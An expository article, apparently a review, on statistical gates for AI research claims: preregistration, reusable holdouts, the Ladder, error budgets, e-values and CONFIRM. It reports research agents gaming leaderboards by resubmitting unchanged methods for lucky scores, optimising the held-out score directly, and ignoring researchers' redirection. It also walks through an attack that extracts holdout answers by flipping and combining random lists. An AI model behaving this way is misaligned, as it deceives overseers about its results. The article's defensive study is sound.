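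The average can still hide large differences. Under the scaffold that splits questions, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy benchmark while Llama 4 gained 18.8. When each scaffold was compared with direct answers on one benchmark at a time, only four of the twelve comparisons met the equivalence rule. A developer could not use the overall pass to argue that a particular model is safe in a particular scaffold.

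Gringras had also registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks. The data supported only the one for sycophancy, where adding a critic raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points. The critic did not significantly increase excessive refusals, only one of the scaffolds tested reduced bias as predicted, and truthfulness changed although Gringras had predicted it would not.

The sycophancy questions in the original plan turned out to be factual questions about AI, which do not measure sycophancy. Gringras replaced them in an addendum after early data collection had used them, and kept the old questions as a control. The supported prediction is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if tested with the original questions.

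Gringras lists nine departures from the plan, four of which were resolved by the final analysis. The other five include adding a sixth model, changing the main statistical model, and limiting answer length to a value that a configuration error had set too low for the scaffolds. Separately, the study excluded 2,000 sycophancy answers because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A gatekeeper should therefore check that the answers came from the model named in the plan.

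These departures matter more for small effects than for large ones. The 7.3-point drop was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis. The 0.8-point changes were no longer significant when Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6, which had also helped build the evaluation software.

### Objections to registration

Registration does not improve a weak theory or a bad measure. A probe that only detects transcript length can pass a registered test just as it passed an unregistered one, and it will probably pass a registered replication too. Registered reports partly address this, because reviewers examine the measure while the authors can still change it. In Gringras's study, someone who had read a sample of the registered questions might have noticed that they were not about sycophancy. Reviewers have to check what a test measures whether or not the study is registered.

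Another objection is that researchers often depart from their plans. Some departures are necessary, and forbidding them would force researchers to report analyses they know are wrong. Vaccaro accepts departures if researchers disclose and justify them.

The timing of a change to the registered analysis matters more than its justification, which is not enough on its own because p-hackers also have plausible reasons for their choices. If the submitter made the change before seeing any results, the gatekeeper can treat it as an amendment to the plan. A change made afterwards is a new attempt, and the submitter should report the registered analysis beside it wherever possible.

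Vaccaro argues that researchers who register studies can still explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and can then confirm a surprise in a new registered study. This is a reply to researchers who fear that registration will discourage exploration, which has produced many surprising findings about AI models. Gringras's work supports Vaccaro's argument. After seeing the main results, Gringras designed a further experiment, labelled exploratory, that compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On the three safety benchmarks it covered, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on the open-ended versions, a larger difference than most of the scaffold effects. A gate can accept such a result as a reason for further testing without accepting it as an established claim.

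Vaccaro also argues that preregistration is more valuable when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because undisclosed searching is then easier. This is right, but an agent can also write a hundred registrations in an afternoon. A registry makes attempts easier to count, but someone still has to count them and raise the standard of proof as the number grows.

Dishonest submitters can also run trials first and register afterwards. Vaccaro's template asks about earlier trials, but this catches only submitters who answer truthfully or leave records that contradict their answers. The gatekeeper is better protected if it controls something the submitter cannot obtain before registering, such as a future model or hidden test data.

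### What a submission must lock

The plan should be short enough to read alongside the results. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises a preregistration of 6,247 words, arguing that readers seldom finish such documents. Long prompts and code can go in attached files. The gatekeeper should keep a dated copy of everything, or a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

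| Item | What the plan must fix |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence naming the model, the behaviour and the conditions it covers |
| System | Exact model version, tools and scaffold, with a check on which model answers |
| Prompts | Full text, including system instructions and examples |
| Sampling | Temperature, random seeds where available, length limits and runs per question |
| Data | Exact test items, their source and who has already seen them |
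| Scoring | Code or written criteria, and the version and prompt of any AI scorer |
| Exclusions and retries | Treatment of refusals, errors and unreadable answers, and the maximum number of retries |
| Stopping rule | Sample size, or the schedule of looks and the threshold at each |
| Decision rule | One main outcome, one analysis and the result that counts as a pass, with a margin for any claim of no difference |
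| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting to try, and how to combine the results |
| Earlier attempts | Prompts, layers, models and analyses already tried, and all related registrations |
| Changes | How to record a departure, and which departures count as a new attempt |

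## Testing each attempt on unseen evidence and limiting feedback

A locked plan covers one test. If the claim fails and its author revises it, the next test needs evidence that played no part in the revision. This evidence usually comes from a *holdout*, data that the gatekeeper keeps out of all development and uses only to test finished claims. A holdout is fully reliable only for the first test, because the author learns something about the data from the verdict, and any revision made in response depends on that data.

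In *ProxyGuard*, Mahato and Dhungana (2026) measured the damage in a simulation of stand-in datasets, such as synthetic records that replace private ones. A stand-in is valid if models built on it do well enough on the real data, called the target. All 20 candidates in the simulation were invalid. In each of 5,000 trials, they picked the candidate with the smallest p-value on a target sample and then decided whether to validate it.

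| Final test | False validation |
|---|---|
| Same target sample again | 43.5% |
| Sealed sample that played no part in the choice | 3.1% |
| Same sample, with a correction for all 20 candidates | 2.4% |

The first figure is close to the 47% that the formula for independent attempts gives for 20 attempts at 3.1% each. The last row shows that a gatekeeper can safely test many candidates on one sample if they were all fixed beforehand and the test corrects for their number. Correcting for reuse is harder when each result shapes the next candidate.

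### How reported scores give away the answers

An author with no skill can raise a score if the gatekeeper reports it after every attempt. Suppose the holdout is 100 transcripts, half deceptive and half honest, and the author submits a list of 100 random answers. If the list scores 53, the author keeps it because it is slightly better than chance on these particular transcripts. If it scores 46, the author flips every answer to get a list that would score 54. After collecting several such lists, the author can raise the score by taking the majority answer for each transcript.

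Each list, whether kept or flipped, gets 54 answers right on average. The lists make different mistakes, so the majority answer is right more often than a typical list.

| Random lists sent | Average score of the best single list | Average score of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 57 | 60 |
| 25 | 60 | 66 |
| 49 | 61 | 71 |

With the passing bar at 59, the author needs only nine random lists to make the combined list more likely than not to pass. The author has learned some of the answers for these 100 transcripts but nothing about deception.

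*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards low-scoring lists instead of flipping them. With k lists and a holdout of n examples, the combined list scores above chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n). In the paper's simulated contest, a secret 4,000 of the 12,000 labels determined the score. The combined list soon scored much better than chance on those 4,000, but it was still right only about half the time on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores protects against this only if the steps are larger than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels and 10 points for 100 transcripts.

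An analyst can overfit a holdout set through ordinary validation, without any intent to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 development examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 features of random noise. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the development data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and built a classifier from the strongest 500. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout could no longer provide a fair final test because the analyst had already used it to choose the features.

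### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, called Thresholdout, that lets an author consult the holdout many times. It works as follows.

1. The author sends something that the gatekeeper can score on every example, such as a probe's answers.
2. The gatekeeper calculates the average score on the development data and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the gatekeeper adds random noise, the reply is the development average. The author already knew that figure, and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees with it.
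4. If they differ by more, the reply is the holdout average plus random noise, and the gatekeeper deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the gatekeeper stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single example, so the author cannot work out individual answers the way the list-flipping attack does. The procedure counts a question against the author's limit only if it exposes overfitting, meaning a development score that does not hold up on other data.

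With high probability, every reply is within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that expose overfitting must grow more slowly than the square of that size.

In the noise experiment, the procedure prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the features a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. They used a threshold of four percentage points, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much. They set both the threshold and the noise lower than their proof requires.

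### The Ladder

The Ladder is simpler and adds no noise. Blum and Hardt designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard and try to improve them.

1. The gatekeeper scores the first submission, rounds the score to a fixed step, and reports it.
2. For each later submission, the gatekeeper compares the new score with the best reported so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than the step, the gatekeeper reports it, again rounded.
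4. Otherwise the gatekeeper repeats the old best score, so the author cannot tell a near miss from a disaster.

This defeats the list-flipping attack because most random lists produce no new information. Every improvement also makes the next one less likely.

Blum and Hardt place no limit on the number of submissions. After k submissions, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. The guarantee does not cover the other submissions, whose scores the author never learns. In a second version, which needs no fixed step, the gatekeeper reports a new score if it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt describe this test as mainly heuristic. When they tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a competition run by the company Kaggle, the ranking barely changed.

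A small holdout weakens this protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when an entrant has several accounts, the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI agent can easily open new accounts, so a gatekeeper should keep one Ladder per claim rather than one per account.

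### How much data the guarantees need

The table shows how many holdout examples are enough, under the published bounds, to keep the error below 10 percentage points with 95% probability.

| Attempts | All fixed in advance, one holdout | Fresh holdout for each attempt, total | Ladder, best score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 26,000 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | 34,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 43,000 |

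For 100 questions and a budget of ten, the bound for Thresholdout requires about 14 million examples. These are worst-case figures, and Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with 10,000 examples. But a gatekeeper with a few hundred transcripts cannot claim either guarantee.

For ten attempts, testing each one on 300 new examples is the simplest method, and it needs the least data of the methods that let authors adapt. The Ladder becomes worthwhile after about a hundred attempts. Committing to every attempt in advance needs by far the least data overall, but it prevents authors from learning from failure.

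### What to tell a rejected author

A gatekeeper can also protect a small holdout by giving less feedback. Suppose it replies only "rejected" to each failed claim and ends the process when a claim passes. An author who reaches the sixth attempt has received the same reply five times, whatever the holdout contains. The replies gave no guidance, so the author could have written all six attempts in advance. The cumulative false acceptance rate over k attempts is therefore at most k × a, where a is the rate for a single attempt on its own.

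A more informative reply lets the author tailor the next attempt more closely to the holdout. Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, therefore gives yes-or-no answers and limits how many of them can reveal a failed validation. If the replies so far could have come out in h different ways, a false claim's chance of passing the next attempt is at most h × a.

| Reply after each failure | Possible sets of replies before the sixth attempt | What an honest author learns |
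|---|---|---|
| Full critique | No practical limit | What to repair |
| One of five named failures | 3,125 | Where to look |
| Pass or fail only | 1 | That something is wrong |
| No reply until the end | 1 | Nothing in time to use it |

A score out of 100 gives an author far more information than a named failure. A failing score can take any value from 0 to 58, so the five replies before the sixth attempt can form 715 million different sequences. If the gatekeeper instead replied with one of five named failures, the bar would have to rise from 59 to 72 to guarantee that a false claim has less than a 5% chance of passing on the sixth attempt. The real danger is lower because few authors could exploit the replies fully.

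When only one claim is tested and the process stops at the first pass, telling the author "pass" or "fail" after each attempt gives the same protection as withholding all replies until the end. When several claims share a holdout, replying after each attempt protects less, because an author can use a pass on one claim to guide the next. Withholding every verdict until all the claims have been submitted prevents this.

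Limiting feedback also makes it harder for honest authors to get true claims accepted. Suppose they submit 100 true claims, of which 20 fail because of coding errors and the rest each have a 91% chance of passing. If the gate replies only pass or fail, and the authors of the 20 cannot find their errors, those claims keep failing and the gate accepts about 73. If a critique led all 20 to fix their code, the gate would accept about 91.

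Gatekeepers need to limit only the feedback that depends on holdout results, and much of what honest authors need to know does not depend on them. A gatekeeper can explain in full that a file will not load, that the code reads the wrong layer, or that the plan leaves out a control. A reviewer can also criticise results on the development data as often as the author likes. If an author needs a detailed explanation of a holdout failure, the gatekeeper can give it, but must then treat those examples as development data and use a new holdout for the next attempt.

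New data prevents the author from exploiting earlier answers, but each test still has its own chance of error. Mahato and Dhungana tested a series of invalid candidates, each on 250 new target records with the same 5% threshold. At least one candidate passed in 3% of trials after one round, 27% after ten and 80% after fifty. Dividing an error budget among the rounds kept the fifty-round rate at 3%. They add that such a budget does not make a target reusable once its results have shaped the next candidate.

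### Why years of reuse did little harm

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found little evidence that almost a decade of testing on the same public test sets had inflated image-recognition scores, although theory suggests it should have inflated them badly. The researchers built new test sets for two benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and by 11% to 14% on the other. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come merely from learning the old answers, later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new test sets. Accuracy seems to have dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

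Despite this reuse, a gate could still have picked the best model, but a model that barely met a fixed accuracy threshold on the old images would have fallen below it on the new ones. Safety claims usually require a fixed level of performance, so this evidence is less reassuring for a release decision than for a ranking.

Blum and Hardt suggest why reusing a test set is often harmless. Researchers who use it only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, because they ignore small differences, which contain most of the noise.

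Kaggle's competitions allow a more direct check, because entrants see their score on a public part of the test set while a private part decides the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that the two scores generally move together, although some competitions have large gaps. Problems arise when someone searches for small improvements. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth in the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. AI agents can do this kind of search much faster.

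Some current test sets are also small relative to the number of scores reported on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, but the number of scores doesn't show how much occurred.

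### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described experiments at Anthropic that gave research agents this opportunity and measured what carried over. The experiments covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods to reduce it in a small open model.

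The agents received scores on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks and tried to raise them. They never saw the test questions, and they submitted trained models instead of lists of answers, so they could not flip answers as in the attack above. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results. Another benchmark for the same failure stayed hidden. The agents' instructions did not name it or give examples from it, and the operating system blocked access to its data.

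The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The best method for each failure closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. On the hidden benchmark, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods for further tests. After that, they no longer treated the hidden benchmark as unseen evidence for the chosen methods, and relied on new tests with an automated auditor and with larger models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

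Improvements carried over much less reliably when the agents optimised for only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On three benchmarks it had never been scored on, it closed 69%, 2% and −12%, the last meaning that it made the model worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the unseen benchmarks was close to zero. The agents never saw the questions, so they could not have memorised them. They more likely found methods that suited the style of one benchmark, which more questions of the same kind would not have exposed. A holdout for a broad claim therefore needs different kinds of test as well as new examples.

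The auditor provided a further check on the leaderboard. One AI model invented scenarios meant to provoke the failure, and the worst behaviour in each conversation was scored from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
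| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the leaderboard was about as safe as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that progress may be slow at that level. They tested four methods for each of two failures, too few to tell which explanation is right. Whichever it is, a gatekeeper should give little weight to the last few points of a score that agents have spent two days raising.

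The experiment also had a pass-or-fail check for whether training had damaged general ability. It rejected a method only if the drop was statistically significant, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten followed instructions less well than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no effect on this ability, all ten would score lower by chance only about once in a thousand times. The hidden benchmark could not detect this decline because it measured only the failure the agents were trying to fix.

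### Resubmitting for luck

Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

Also in August 2026, another group of researchers found more of this behaviour in three of their own projects. Each run used four to six Claude agents, most runs lasted about 16 hours, and a typical run produced a couple of hundred submissions. The agents saw their held-out scores on a leaderboard after every submission, so the held-out test no longer worked as a holdout. One agent dismissed the development test as uninformative and worked directly on the held-out score. Another decided that the held-out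 score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row.

The researcher in charge had thought this run went well. The group discovered the misbehaviour by pausing copies of the agents partway through, asking what they were trying to achieve, and having another model judge the answers. An agent can lie when asked, so these answers are best used to decide which parts of the log someone should read.

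The problem was worse in a writing task with an AI judge. After about 150 submissions the text had barely changed, and the agents were resubmitting it until the judge happened to give a high score. The researchers told them to concentrate on good research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

In the most successful project, early submissions reached the maximum score, so the score stopped being useful almost immediately. The agents then devised their own harder tests and used them to improve their methods. A second run of the task went much the same way. This is only one task, but it suggests that capable agents can make progress even with a less informative score.

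Such runs are hard to inspect partly because of their volume, and the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the runs went on. People also tend to look for what they expect, and the researcher who dismissed a second run of the writing task had missed an agent that was collecting real data. One proposed remedy is to have each agent write instructions from which a second agent builds the scored solution, so that an agent that writes unclear instructions would score badly. This would not stop agents from resubmitting the same work in the hope of a better score, but a gatekeeper can prevent that by keeping the first score of any unchanged submission.

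## Counting attempts and raising the standard of proof

The chance of accepting a false claim grows with each attempt, even if every attempt uses new data. A gatekeeper can limit this chance by setting an *error budget*, the maximum probability of ever accepting the claim if it is false, and dividing it among all the attempts. Each attempt then faces a stricter test than a single attempt would.

If the number of attempts is known in advance, the simplest method is to divide the error budget equally among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With a budget of 5% and ten attempts, each gets 0.5%. For the agent with six tries at the deception probe, each gets 0.83%, which raises the passing score from 59 correct transcripts to 63, so the agent's final score of 60 would fail. The correction also makes it harder for good probes to pass. A probe that is right on 65% of transcripts in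 the long run passes about 70% of the time when the passing score is 63, compared with 91% when it is 59.

If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the shares have to shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than the budget. One such schedule gives attempt r a share of

6δ / (π²r²),

where δ is the whole budget. It works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. The table applies it to a budget of 5%, with 100 new transcripts for each attempt.

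| Attempt | Share of the budget | Passing score | Chance that a 65% accurate probe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 60 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 63 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 64 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 68 | 30% |

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use budgets of this kind to decide when a self-improving system may adopt a change to itself. They prove that the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement stays within the budget, even if earlier results shape later proposals. Each test must keep its stated error rate given everything that happened before it, but the tests don't have to be independent.

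Late attempts need more data to have a reasonable chance of passing. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test limited to 512 observations detected a weak improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 5% of the time at the stricter level their schedule set for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would have detected it only 15% of the time. The amount of data needed grows slowly, however. By their formula, a test with 80% power needs about 1.7 times as much data on the tenth attempt as on the first, and 2.4 times as much on the hundredth.

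A budget is not always worth using. Wu and colleagues simulated self-improving systems over 40 rounds of proposed changes in four settings. When they tested every change at 5% with no budget, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. A budget cut this to 0.2% or less, but the systems adopted fewer real improvements, used more data and ended up performing worse. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and very few were harmful. A budget therefore makes more sense for a safety claim, where one false acceptance can have serious consequences, than for small edits that are easy to undo.

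### What counts as an attempt

An attempt begins when the gatekeeper opens the test data for a claim. Wu and colleagues set aside the attempt's share of the budget before anyone sees a result, and they count tests that fail or stop partway. Otherwise a submitter could abort a test that was going badly and start again. Five versions of a probe submitted together count as five attempts, unless the gatekeeper uses a single test designed for all five. Work on development data doesn't count, because the gate never accepts a claim based on it. Resubmitting an unchanged claim doesn't count either if the gatekeeper returns the old verdict.

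The gatekeeper should keep the count, since a submitter can leave out sessions that went badly. Wu and colleagues put the record of how much of the budget has been used, the evaluator, and access to the test data in a protected layer that the self-improving system cannot modify. Restarting the system must not reset the count.

If attempts are counted by a claim's wording, an author can reset the count by rewording the claim. Each revision then gets the first attempt's 3.0% share of the error budget, and after six independent attempts the chance of at least one false acceptance is 17% instead of the intended maximum of 5%. Splitting a claim has a similar effect. "The probe detects deception" can become five claims about five kinds of deception, each with its own 5% budget. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is then up to 23%.

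To prevent this, the gatekeeper can set one budget for each question, such as whether a particular model contains a readable signal of deception, and count every claim that would answer the question against that budget. Deciding which claims belong together takes judgment. If the question is too broad, unrelated claims draw on the same budget, and a good probe may fail because of someone else's earlier mistakes.

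### Evidence that can be checked after every trial

So far each attempt has been a test of fixed size. An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 if the claim is false. It lets the gatekeeper check the evidence any number of times within a single attempt.

An e-value is like the money someone holds after betting $1 that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the bet doesn't make money on average, so the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If the bettor stakes all the money on each new trial, the total is the running product of the e-values. By *Ville's inequality*, if the claim is false, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. For any other error rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

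Suppose a developer wants to show that a system misbehaves in fewer than 1% of trials. The evidence score starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The gate accepts the claim when the score reaches 20.

These factors compare how probable each result is at a failure rate of 0.1% and at a failure rate of 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is

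0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

and at any higher rate it is below 1. The running product is therefore a valid measure of evidence against every failure rate of 1% or more.

With no failures, the e-value reaches 20 after 332 trials. Each failure divides it by ten, which takes about 255 more clean trials to make up, so a system that fails once needs 587 trials in total. An ordinary fixed test at the 5% level requires 299 trials with no failures. The e-value test needs 33 more trials than that even with no failures, but the developer can check the result after every trial and continue after a failure, which the fixed test doesn't permit.

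| True failure rate | Chance of ever passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100%, after about 445 trials on average |
| 0.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.1% |

A system with a failure rate of 0.5% meets the requirement but passes only about half the time, because the test's bet assumes a rate of 0.1%. At any true rate above about 0.4%, the evidence tends to shrink. The gatekeeper can instead place several bets in parallel, each assuming a different rate, and average their e-values, since the average is also a valid e-value. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, do this for robots that must avoid obstacles. They note that such a certificate describes past risk, so their controller adds a buffer in case the risk rises. An AI system may likewise fail more often once people start using it in new ways.

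The calculation also assumes that nobody picks easy trials. It requires that, if the true failure rate in use is 1% or more, every trial has at least a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The gatekeeper can ensure this by drawing trials at random from the intended use.

A revised system needs a new test, with the evidence starting again at 1. Suppose a system completes 300 clean trials and then fails, so that the evidence drops from 15.1 to 1.5. The developer finds the cause, retrains the system and asks to continue from 15.1. That would erase the failure while keeping the clean trials, which came from the old version. Retraining may also have introduced other failures.

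The new version also needs its own share of the error budget, because reusing the same threshold would give the developer another 5% chance of a false acceptance. Each version's threshold is 1 divided by its share. Under the schedule above, that is 33 for the first version and 132 for the second, so the second needs more clean trials.

### Turning a reviewer's score into evidence

An e-value requires a known limit on how often false claims produce each result, but an AI reviewer's score of 8 out of 10 has no such limit. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) provides one for systems that write an answer, have it scored and revise it until they release it.

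One method first collects incorrect answers that received high scores. For each new answer, it calculates what fraction of these known failures scored at least as well and converts that fraction into an e-value. It multiplies the e-values from successive rounds and releases an answer only when the product reaches 1/α. Several fairly good scores can together provide enough evidence even if none would alone.

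The guarantee limits how often the system releases an answer to a task it can't solve reliably. It doesn't limit wrong answers on tasks that the system could eventually have solved. It also depends on new failures scoring no better than the collected ones. That may stop being true if an agent learns what the reviewer likes, and the gatekeeper would then need a new collection of failures.

### The Bayesian objection

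Many Bayesian statisticians object to corrections for early looks at the data. In a Bayesian analysis, data change an opinion only through the likelihood, which is how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Suppose a system fails twice in 500 trials. The ratio between the probability of those results under a 0.1% failure rate and under a 1% rate is the same whether the developer planned 500 trials or stopped there because the figures looked good. The decision to stop depended only on results that everyone can see, so it adds no information about the failure rate. A correction for stopping would make the strength of the evidence depend on what the developer intended.

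The worked example is consistent with this argument. Its running product is a likelihood ratio, and Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, note that e-values include likelihood ratios and Bayes factors. A Bayesian comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 1% would multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by 20 when the product reaches 20, regardless of when or why testing stopped. The resulting probability depends on the prior. If the lower rate had a 10% chance of being correct beforehand, it now has a 69% chance, not 95%.

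However, this protection depends on the prior, the set of probabilities assigned before the data arrive. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely for a probe, updates those probabilities after each transcript, and accepts the probe once there is a 95% probability that its accuracy exceeds 50%. If the probe is useless, this is almost the same as running an ordinary one-sided 5% test after every transcript, so the analyst, like Robbins's unscrupulous experimenter, is certain to accept it eventually.

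A Bayesian can answer that the analyst's prior was bad because it gave no weight to an accuracy of exactly 50%. If the analyst had assigned a nonzero probability to the probe being useless, and judged the probe by the resulting Bayes factor, Ville's inequality would apply again. But the people who want a claim to pass often choose the prior, and a gatekeeper may have no good way to correct it. Calculating the error rate on the assumption that the claim is false avoids this problem because it needs no prior.

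Both sides agree that hidden data are a problem. The report on the deception probe left out five failures, so it would have misled a Bayesian too. A gatekeeper who applies a valid e-value to all the data can ignore why the submitter stopped, but still has to find out about any attempts the submitter left out.

### Accepting changes to a self-revising agent

Some AI agents improve themselves by editing their own instructions, usually keeping an edit if it raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that an agent that does this hundreds of times is p-hacking.

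PACE replaces this rule with a betting test. The old and new versions of the agent answer the same problems, and the test ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. The evidence starts at 1. The test multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old version is right. The agent adopts the edit if the evidence reaches 20, which happens if the new version gets eight wins in a row from the start.

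ZayxShawn tested the method on small language models solving school mathematics problems. The agents judged edits on the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn used a separate set of 120 to check whether the edits had helped. In one experiment the starting instructions contained a harmful line, so removing it was a real improvement. With the usual rule, the agents adopted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. With PACE they adopted only the real improvement. An ordinary fixed-size paired test did equally well here, so the main benefit came from demanding solid evidence. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule in the reported comparison, because it could stop early.

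In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied at random. The usual rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and at least 72% of them did not help. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. But PACE can miss part of a modest improvement. When the harmful line was milder, it gained 14 points and the usual rule gained 18, although 17% of the edits the usual rule adopted were harmful.

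PACE limits the error rate for each edit but not for the whole run. Over 100 useless edits, it could adopt up to five on average and still be within that limit. ZayxShawn tried a correction across edits but rejected it because, at a strict setting, it missed the real improvement entirely. Reusing the same 40 problems is another weakness, since an edit chosen for its effect on them may already be fitted to them. These weaknesses matter less for edits that an agent can undo than for a decision to release a model.

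### CONFIRM: a gate that counts revisions

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines locked plans, counted attempts and holdout data in a gate for AI agents that analyse brain scans. A language model turns a question into a plan that fixes the effect to test, its expected direction, the groups of patients, the variables to adjust for, the datasets, the number of tests and the thresholds for passing. Software locks the plan before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five checks, so the language model does not decide the verdict.

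| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Search history | The result stays significant after a correction for every test tried |
| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for any measured difference in site, scanner or software that is linked to the predictor |
| Power | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | The effect is significant in the same direction in every replication dataset |

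CONFIRM bases the correction on the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests recorded in the agent's log and the tests the code ran. The agent therefore gains nothing by declaring too few. A claim fails if its search history is undocumented.

Wei and colleagues tested the gate on 150 claims they had deliberately built with flaws, and it accepted none. Four alternatives, including AI reviewers and a plain significance threshold, accepted between 23% and 38%. Even though the AI reviewers had been told when patients and healthy volunteers were mostly scanned at different sites, they often accepted claims with this flaw. But the gate also rejected 59% of the claims that published research supports. Most of these had failed to replicate in the second dataset, so some may be weaker than the literature suggests.

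When Wei and colleagues removed only the correction for the number of attempts, none of the acceptance rates changed, because other checks caught the same claims. Removing the stability check also changed nothing, but removing the confound check raised the share of flawed claims accepted by 24 percentage points.

The gate then ran on 289 new plans written by the agent and rejected 215. GPT-5.5 revised each rejected claim for up to three rounds, proposing up to five candidates per round. A program blocked any candidate that changed the predictor, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, that dropped a variable from the adjustment, or that only reworded the claim. Candidates could still use a related outcome or a subgroup, but each one added to the count. A claim that began with one declared test and went through all 15 candidates would need a p-value below 5%/16, or 0.31%. Candidates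 that passed early had to pass again using the final count.

Wei and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. After the search ended, they tested successful candidates on holdout data wherever suitable data existed.

| Feedback | Candidates run | Passed all checks | Supported on holdout, of those tested there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only that the claim failed | 3,073 | 49 | 7% |
| Asked to criticise its own analysis | 2,161 | 54 | 9% |
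| Told which checks failed | 2,971 | 70 | 17% |

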